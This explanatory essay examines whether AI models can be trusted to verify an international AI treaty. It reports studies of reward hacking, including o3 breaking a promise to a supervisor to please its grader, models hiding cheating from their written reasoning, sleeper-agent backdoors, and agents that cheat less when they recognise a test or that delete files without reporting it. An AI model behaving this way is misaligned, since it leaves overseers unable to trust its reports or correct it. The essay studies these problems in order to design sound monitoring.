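During reinforcement learning, a model can score well by doing the task as intended, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Both approaches lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model was following its grader by changing what it believed the grader preferred. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used an AI model to write thousands of fictitious memos, articles and transcripts describing a world in which the grader preferred one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each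 copy then behaved as its own grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader. The researchers had to set the parties against each other because, in early trials, a model that learned one party's preference often assumed that the others shared it.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Most of the tests concerned neutral points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the documents instead described a disagreement between users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little from version to version. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to anything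 they read.

A harder test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

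The late version already broke promises at a rate close to the 87 percent before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents had not taught it to do this. It mostly stopped once it believed that the grader would reward honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, gave a similar pattern.

The method also identified two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

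During training, someone would have to grade a monitoring AI's verdicts, which would be difficult because violations are rare. In the example above, an AI that always answered "no violation" would be right 99.999 percent of the time. Trainers would have to add many more violations to the training data than occur in practice, and might then produce an AI that overestimates how common they are. After training, people would review some of its verdicts. If they usually overturned accusations against powerful states, and the developer used their decisions for further training, the AI could learn to stop making such accusations. It could thus acquire governments' long-standing reluctance to accuse one another without any official ordering it.

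None of the models in these experiments judged compliance with a treaty. The trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues cannot be sure that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency, but it does not show how far safety training would reduce it or whether it would affect a model trained only to classify workloads.

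### Written reasoning that leaves things out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the two sides might try to detect bad motives by reading a monitoring AI's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended investing in this method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

Google has since measured one way in which it can break. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose results are quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the course of the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words connected with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without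 mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without that pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant.

Anyone judging this model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that it was cheating less, when it was probably cheating more. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them, the shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning became about four times as common.

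Developers should therefore not reward or punish a monitoring AI for what its reasoning contains. An agreement could forbid such training, and inspectors could check the training code for it. *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes agents that refuse to breach a treaty, suggests that states might also negotiate limits on hidden, uninterpretable reasoning. Google's run was small, however, and at its end the model still disclosed almost two thirds of its shortcuts. Written reasoning remains useful for finding problems, but a record that shows no problems is weak evidence that none exist.

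Some newer models may write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. States could choose a monitoring AI without this feature, though it might be less capable. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because in Rowstron's design for an AI auditor, only the owner of the files can read the auditor's explanation. The state with the most reason to doubt a clean verdict would therefore never see the reasoning behind it.

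### Why a rival's model is suspect

If an American company supplied the monitoring AI, China would have to consider whether the company, or an intelligence agency, had trained it to overlook certain American projects. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese model. A hash can prove that the file in the sealed room is the one both sides approved, but it doesn't show how the model will behave.

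Developers can give a model a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment that Højmark and colleagues cite, researchers deliberately trained deceptive models whose behaviour survived later safety training. Ordinary use would be unlikely to reveal such a behaviour, and no one could test every possible input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 20 tokens, and a computer testing a million per second would get through about 3 × 10¹³ in a year.

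The alternative is to inspect the weights. In ordinary software, an inspector can look for the instruction that makes an exception for certain files. A model has no such instruction, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and the same numbers take part in many tasks. Researchers can detect some things inside a model. Anthropic, for example, found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some in which it had written nothing about one. But the researchers knew what they were looking for and had examples of the model at work. A planted behaviour might leave no trace until its trigger appeared, and inspectors would not know the trigger. They might find a hidden behaviour, but they cannot yet show that a model has none.

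### Four remedies

The two sides could reduce their suspicion in several ways, which they could also combine.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training from agreed data | Secret changes to the training | Flaws in the data, and habits that nobody intended |
| A separate model from each side | One side's bias in its own favour | Mistakes both models share, and many disputes |
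| Published tests | Known weaknesses | Models that behave differently in tests |
| Older or narrower models | Abilities that nobody has had time to study | Work too complicated for them to judge |

Under joint training, engineers from both states would agree on the code and data, choose the random starting weights together and re-run parts of the training to confirm the record. This would be strong evidence that nobody had altered the model afterwards, but the data would still be a weak point. In the o3 experiments, about 10 million tokens of documents for each party were enough to change the models' behaviour. That would be one millionth of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, which is far too large for inspectors to read. The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the researchers trained the models on these documents last and separately from other data, which gave the documents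 more influence than they would have if scattered through a large collection. The two states could also filter the data independently and keep only what both accepted.

A jointly trained model would probably be well behind the frontier, since neither state would want to contribute its best methods. Starting from an open model, whose weights anyone can download, would save most of the work. But one side's companies may have made that model, and joint work on it might not remove a tendency they had planted. Joint training also would not prevent a tendency to please graders, which can arise without anyone planting it.

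With separate models, each state would examine the same evidence using an AI it had built itself. Neither state would have to trust the other's model, and neither could clear its own companies alone. The drawback is that people would have to settle every disagreement between the models. If each model had the error rates in the earlier example and made its mistakes independently, the two would disagree about roughly 2,000 honest workloads in every million, but only 0.2 violations on average. If one state's model cleared all of its own side's work, every alert from the rival's model about that work would become a dispute, and reviewers would again face a thousand false alarms for ten violations.

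The reviewers would also need to see confidential evidence, which the monitoring AI was meant to keep from foreign officials. The models could first re-examine each dispute using other records, or answer narrower questions about it, so that people had to review only a few cases. In those cases, the inspected state might let a small group of reviewers read the files inside the sealed room. Some secrets would leak, but far fewer than if people had read everything.

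#### What published tests can show

Published tests would let each side compare candidates on the same terms. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan released results for how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, which Gray Swan repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, each scored 4.1 percent. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, which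 is awkward because open models would be the easiest for both sides to obtain and study.

High scores are a reason to reject a model. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Low scores are harder to interpret. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. If the result holds up, newer models may score well partly because they recognise the test.

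Verifiers could mix test cases with known answers into the AI's real work, as they would with power monitors. If each state's secret test cases were hard to distinguish from genuine records, the AI would have to treat every case as a possible test. Published tests would still be useful for rejecting bad candidates before this more demanding stage.

#### Choosing an older or narrower model

Researchers have had more time to find an older model's faults, and the model may be less able to tell when someone is testing it. The early version of o3 was far less sensitive to its grader than the late one. But older models are not always simpler or more honest. Fable 5.1 cheated more than its successor with or without the added sentence. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because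 the relevant test did not yet exist. The example supports using models that researchers have studied for a long time, and shows that a first round of tests can miss important abilities.

A narrow model would be a safer choice for questions it can answer. A classifier that learned only to recognise whether a program trains a model needs little knowledge of treaties, governments or graders. Researchers could also test it more thoroughly, because its range of inputs is smaller. But it could not judge whether a research project breaks a rule on capabilities work, so a verifier would still need a more general model for some cases.

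### Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

These remedies tend to favour a monitoring AI that is less capable than the systems whose work it examines. A weaker monitor may still be enough for some tasks, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A simple program can check a formal proof that only a very advanced AI could have discovered, and a modest model could probably answer narrow questions about what a piece of code does. But to tell safety research from capabilities work, the monitor would have to understand the idea behind an experiment, and only the stronger system might be able to do that.

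The gap matters most when the weaker model relies on the stronger one's explanations. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model seeking a flawed grader's approval will pursue what looks correct over what is correct. In a small example, a grading program marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming the model's own account of them, peralice suspected that the grader was at fault, but then compared the account with the code and found that the numbers differed slightly and that the difference was material. A weaker judge should therefore focus on such comparisons and give little weight to how convincing an explanation sounds.

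In one arrangement, each state's strongest model would search the other's records for violations, and a weaker, trusted model would judge the accusations. Each accusation would have to cite specific evidence, such as a line of code or a chain of linked jobs, and the trusted model would check only whether that evidence supported it. A strong model could not easily get a false accusation accepted, because the trusted model would examine the cited evidence directly. It would also matter little if a state's model failed to report that state's own violations, because the rival's model would be searching for them.

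The arrangement has two drawbacks. First, the verifier would have to put a copy of a powerful model in its rival's building, where theft of the weights would be a disaster, so it might send an older model and accept a poorer search. Second, the judge could not settle some accusations by checking a line of code. If it left just 1 percent of a million daily workloads undecided, 10,000 cases a day would have to be settled another way. The strong models could reduce that number by raising only the cases they rated as serious, but people would probably still have to decide the hardest disputes, which concern the purpose of new research.

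The size of the gap also depends on the pace of AI development. If a monitoring AI needs a year of testing before both sides accept it, it will be at least a year behind the frontier when it starts work, and it will fall further behind until they approve a replacement. In a fast race, a year's lag could leave it able to follow little of the research instead of most of it. An agreement that slowed development would keep the gap smaller, so the monitoring would be easiest to trust if it began before the gap grew large.

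## How could the monitoring system be misused?

Even a monitoring AI that both sides trusted would be one part of a larger system of registers, network taps and inspectors, and every part has other uses. A tap that hashes a data centre's traffic could also copy it. A chip register could be used to target an air strike, and a licence that stops chips doing forbidden work could be used to disable them entirely. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose secrets, hold back innovation and centralise information and power.

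### Spying through the inspectors' equipment

The best-documented case of misuse comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched the country for banned weapons. From 1993 it put cameras in factories and laboratories, eventually covering more than 300 sites. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

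Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside the equipment. They placed some relays near important junctions of the Iraqi army's microwave network, whose narrow beams were hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites. The antennas picked up ordinary military messages, which had little to do with banned weapons. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman but neither of its two chairmen. US officials had considered the risk that discovery would discredit arms inspections, but judged discovery unlikely.

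The report relied on anonymous officials and on documents about the operation. Rolf Ekeus, one of the two chairmen, doubted the report because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and should have found the antennas. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it.

The United States did confirm a separate operation to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, officials said UNSCOM had asked for this help. The United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the messages relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Press reports said the information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. In its defence, Washington said that the same Iraqi organisations guarded both the weapons and the regime.

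The confirmed operation may be the more useful warning for AI, because a legitimate search for weapons also produced intelligence for a war, without anyone having to hide an antenna. A tap or an inspector at a cluster that served both customers and an army could also produce military intelligence in the course of legitimate monitoring.

Iran made a similar accusation in November 2026, when its nuclear chief accused the head of the IAEA of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026)). This is an allegation, and *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for its 2025 attack. But RUSI warns that the strikes could convince other states that openness helps an enemy find targets. At the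 end of November, Iran was still rejecting inspections and demanding condemnation of the strikes (Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026)).

Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack. Each could deter an attack with its own missiles. The United States and China might accept a shared register of data centres for the same reason, but a state without such a deterrent would have more to fear from disclosing its locations.

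The best protection against hidden functions is to let the host examine the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use identical devices with simple, published designs. The host would watch the devices being made, scan them, take a random sample apart and physically limit what the rest can transmit.

Suppose the verifier supplies 10,000 taps and the host dismantles 300. The host has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden radio if 100 of the taps contain one, but only a 14 percent chance if five do. A spy who followed the Iraqi example would need only a few in the right places, so the host could also assign the taps to positions at random. If 20 of the 10,000 positions are valuable to a spy, there is about a 1 percent chance that any of the five modified taps ends up in one.

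### Chips with an off switch

Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a signed licence confirming that their work is permitted. Such chips would make a secret data centre useless even if nobody found it. But whoever issued the licences could withhold them during a trade dispute or a war, and a hacker could cause the same slowdown by disabling the licensing system.

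On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip intended for the Chinese market, according to Fortune (2025). The regulator was concerned that outsiders could track the chips or turn them off. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote control. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's location and shutdown technologies were mature. These are reasons for suspicion but do not show that the H20 had an off switch.

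The US Chip Security Act leaves open whether chips will eventually have to include a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic, notes that the bill would also have the Commerce Department study whether chips need further controls, possibly including a kill switch. Both descriptions can be right, since the study could lead to a requirement later. Faisal reports that the same defence package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. China therefore has reason to expect the US to use any control over chips as leverage.

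Sharing control between the rival governments could help, depending on what both must approve. If both must sign every licence, either can stop the chips by refusing. If both must sign an order to shut chips down, neither can coerce the other, but a government that breaks the agreement can block the shutdown of its own chips. Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which the inspected state's own chips issue the licences and the verifier monitors everything those chips send and receive. The verifier would learn which chips were in use but could not stop them. Keeping spare licensing chips in secure places would protect the state against sabotage.

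If the verifier does issue the licences, shorter ones give it more power to coerce. If chips renew their licences on staggered dates every two weeks, the verifier can shut down half of them within a week by refusing renewals. With 180-day licences, that takes 90 days, which leaves time to negotiate. The longer licences would still stop 10,000 hidden chips before they finished the 289-day training run described earlier. They would not stop 100,000 hidden chips, which need only 29 days, but the register should reveal that so many chips are missing. Long licences therefore seem better where the register is good.

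### From data centres to people

A monitoring system can also expand beyond its original purpose through steps that each have a plausible reason, as happened with UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programs. TIME magazine described its "slow slide into espionage", in which inspectors facing Iraqi obstruction turned from monitoring to spying to find hidden weapons.

Better training methods would create a reason to expand AI monitoring. Suppose an agreement covers clusters of 10,000 chips or more, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep covering the same capability, the agreement would have to include clusters of about 1,100 chips after two years and 41 after five. Inspections that began at a few giant data centres would then extend to universities and hospitals.

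The data would also become more personal. Dean and Larsen's workload log would name the person or account responsible for each job, and inspectors would interview staff in private. A government could use these records to find researchers who disagreed with it, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to choose whom to recruit or threaten. In July 2025 an Iranian parliamentary adviser alleged that the IAEA's head had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). Whether or not that is true, a list of a country's leading AI researchers would be similarly sensitive. Ordinary users are exposed too, because an AI that monitors their requests to find people seeking help with biological weapons could search for political dissent if someone changed its instructions.

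Baker and colleagues' scheme already exempts small-scale computing, and they suggest that the threshold for monitoring could start at hundreds of thousands of chips. They would also limit interviews to a narrow list of agreed questions.

Their best argument for restraint is that no agreement can hold back a given capability indefinitely. Verification would cover the newest systems long enough for governments to understand them and prepare defences, so it would not have to keep covering every older capability as smaller machines became able to produce it. With that limit, a group with 41 chips could train today's frontier model unobserved in five years. That might be acceptable for a model that finds software flaws, if companies had fixed the flaws by then, but much harder to accept for one that helped people make a pathogen that still had no vaccine.

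### An inspectorate with its own frontier AI

AI inspectors may need something close to a frontier model to understand frontier research, whereas IAEA inspectors can recognise a bomb without having one. Running that model would take a lot of chips.

An agency that uses AI for monitoring could become a frontier developer without anyone having decided that it should. Suppose its monitoring AI has a trillion weights and reads a million workloads a day, each 100,000 tokens long. If it uses about two operations per weight for each token, it needs 2 × 10²³ operations a day. At the chip speed assumed in the first section, that takes about 5,800 chips running all day. The same chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 500 days, or one of 10²⁵ in 50. The agency would also have access to evidence about every company's methods, and a good reason to train a better monitor.

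Some proposals would deliberately create an international AI developer. Wasil describes the "Island" model proposed by Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. Under this model, a joint laboratory would do advanced research in a secure facility while governments prohibited the same research elsewhere. If one organisation ran both the laboratory and the inspections, it would strengthen its own monopoly each time its inspectors closed a rival project. The IAEA has a milder conflict of interest, because it both promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states do not misuse it.

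A treaty could keep the laboratory and the inspectorate separate, and limit what the inspectorate's chips can do. It could require the small groups of chips with slow connections described earlier, because each group could run the monitoring AI but not train a model of that size. The 5,800 chips would make about 360 groups of 16, and member states could inspect them as they would any other cluster. The agency would then depend on states or companies for its models, which might have hidden behaviours, and it would probably have to use older ones. This would weaken detection, but an agency that secretly trained its own frontier models would be much harder to correct.

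### Who can contest a finding?

A team at an AI safety hackathon looked for signs of unequal power in 128 arms-control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database. It coded each agreement for access (the authority to inspect), burden (the work of reporting and complying) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind. The team concluded that verification has tended to concentrate power, and that an "IAEA for AI" might give most countries a right to complain while a few kept the power to inspect and define compliance.

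The pattern is a useful warning, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the coding covers only the rights each treaty contains, not how states used them or who gained. Two rivals that inspect each other may also not need an appeals clause, because each can respond to an unfair finding by restricting the other's inspectors.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest example of inequality, though it looks fairly mild when coded by its mechanisms. It exempts the recognised nuclear powers' arsenals from the inspections that other members must accept. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and built a bomb. Great powers can also escape scrutiny under treaties that bind everyone equally. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, yet Wasil found that the OPCW had opened no official investigation.

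Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would have most of the chips and the best intelligence-gathering. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on each to watch the other, since each would want to expose its rival's violations. This works only while they remain rivals. If they secretly agreed to ignore each other's breaches, smaller states would still have their own data centres inspected but would have no independent way to check the United States or China.

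A right of appeal would help most if the judges included people from states without frontier companies and the accused could see the evidence. An appeal could correct a false accusation against a small state, but smaller members would also need their own right to request inspections, because an appeal would not help them prove that a large state had broken the agreement.

### What the safeguards cost

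| Safeguard | Misuse it reduces | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Spying and growing surveillance | Inspectors may have to ignore clues outside their remit |
| Verdict-only outputs | Theft of models and methods | Reviewers cannot follow up odd details |
| Control shared between rivals | Coercive shut-offs, bias towards one side | Either side can stall |
| Appeal rights | Unfair findings against weaker states | Delay |
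| Open designs | Hidden functions in equipment | Cheats can practise on a copy |
| Expiry dates | Growing surveillance, an entrenched agency | Monitoring may lapse altogether |

A narrow mandate can limit what inspectors do with their access without limiting the access itself. After the UNSCOM affair, a UN panel recommended using the organisation's own employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and monitoring only for the purposes the Security Council had set. Yet the panel wanted the new system to be "if anything, more intrusive" than the old one, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The body that replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 was weaker, and at first could not share classified information with intelligence agencies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. A ban on sharing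 has a drawback, because international inspectors often learn of violations from those agencies. An AI inspectorate could accept tips without sharing information in return, though agencies might then offer fewer.

Having the system output only a verdict is the strongest protection against theft, but it conflicts with the right of appeal. A state cannot effectively challenge a verdict of "does not match" without knowing the reason for it. Rowstron's encrypted explanation, which only the owner of the files can open, would solve this for the accused. The other side would still have to accept a successful appeal without seeing why it succeeded, unless the judges could read the explanation inside the sealed room. A short verdict also would not protect ordinary users if the system was checking whether they had criticised their government.

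Appeals need not make violations much harder to detect if they come after the inspection. If an appeal could delay inspectors for two weeks, a site with 100,000 chips could complete almost half of a 29-day training run before they arrived. The treaty could instead let inspectors in at once, require them to seal what they collect, and suspend only the penalties until the appeal is over. The host would still have to tolerate an inspection that might prove unjustified.

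Publishing the design of monitoring equipment lets both sides search it for hidden functions, but it also helps a cheat learn how to fool it. Baker and colleagues think the best approach may be to publish some details and keep others confidential. The obvious division is to publish how the equipment works and keep secret which records the verifier will sample and which test questions it will ask. An inspected state could then check the devices for spying functions without learning what it would need to prepare for in order to cheat.

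Expiry dates force governments to justify a monitoring system again, but they may also end it while it is still needed. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START's expiry later ended formal monitoring of the two largest nuclear arsenals. An AI agreement could avoid this by putting expiry dates only on its most intrusive powers, such as reading users' requests or questioning junior staff. Those powers would end after perhaps two years unless both sides renewed them, while the chip register and routine inspections would continue.
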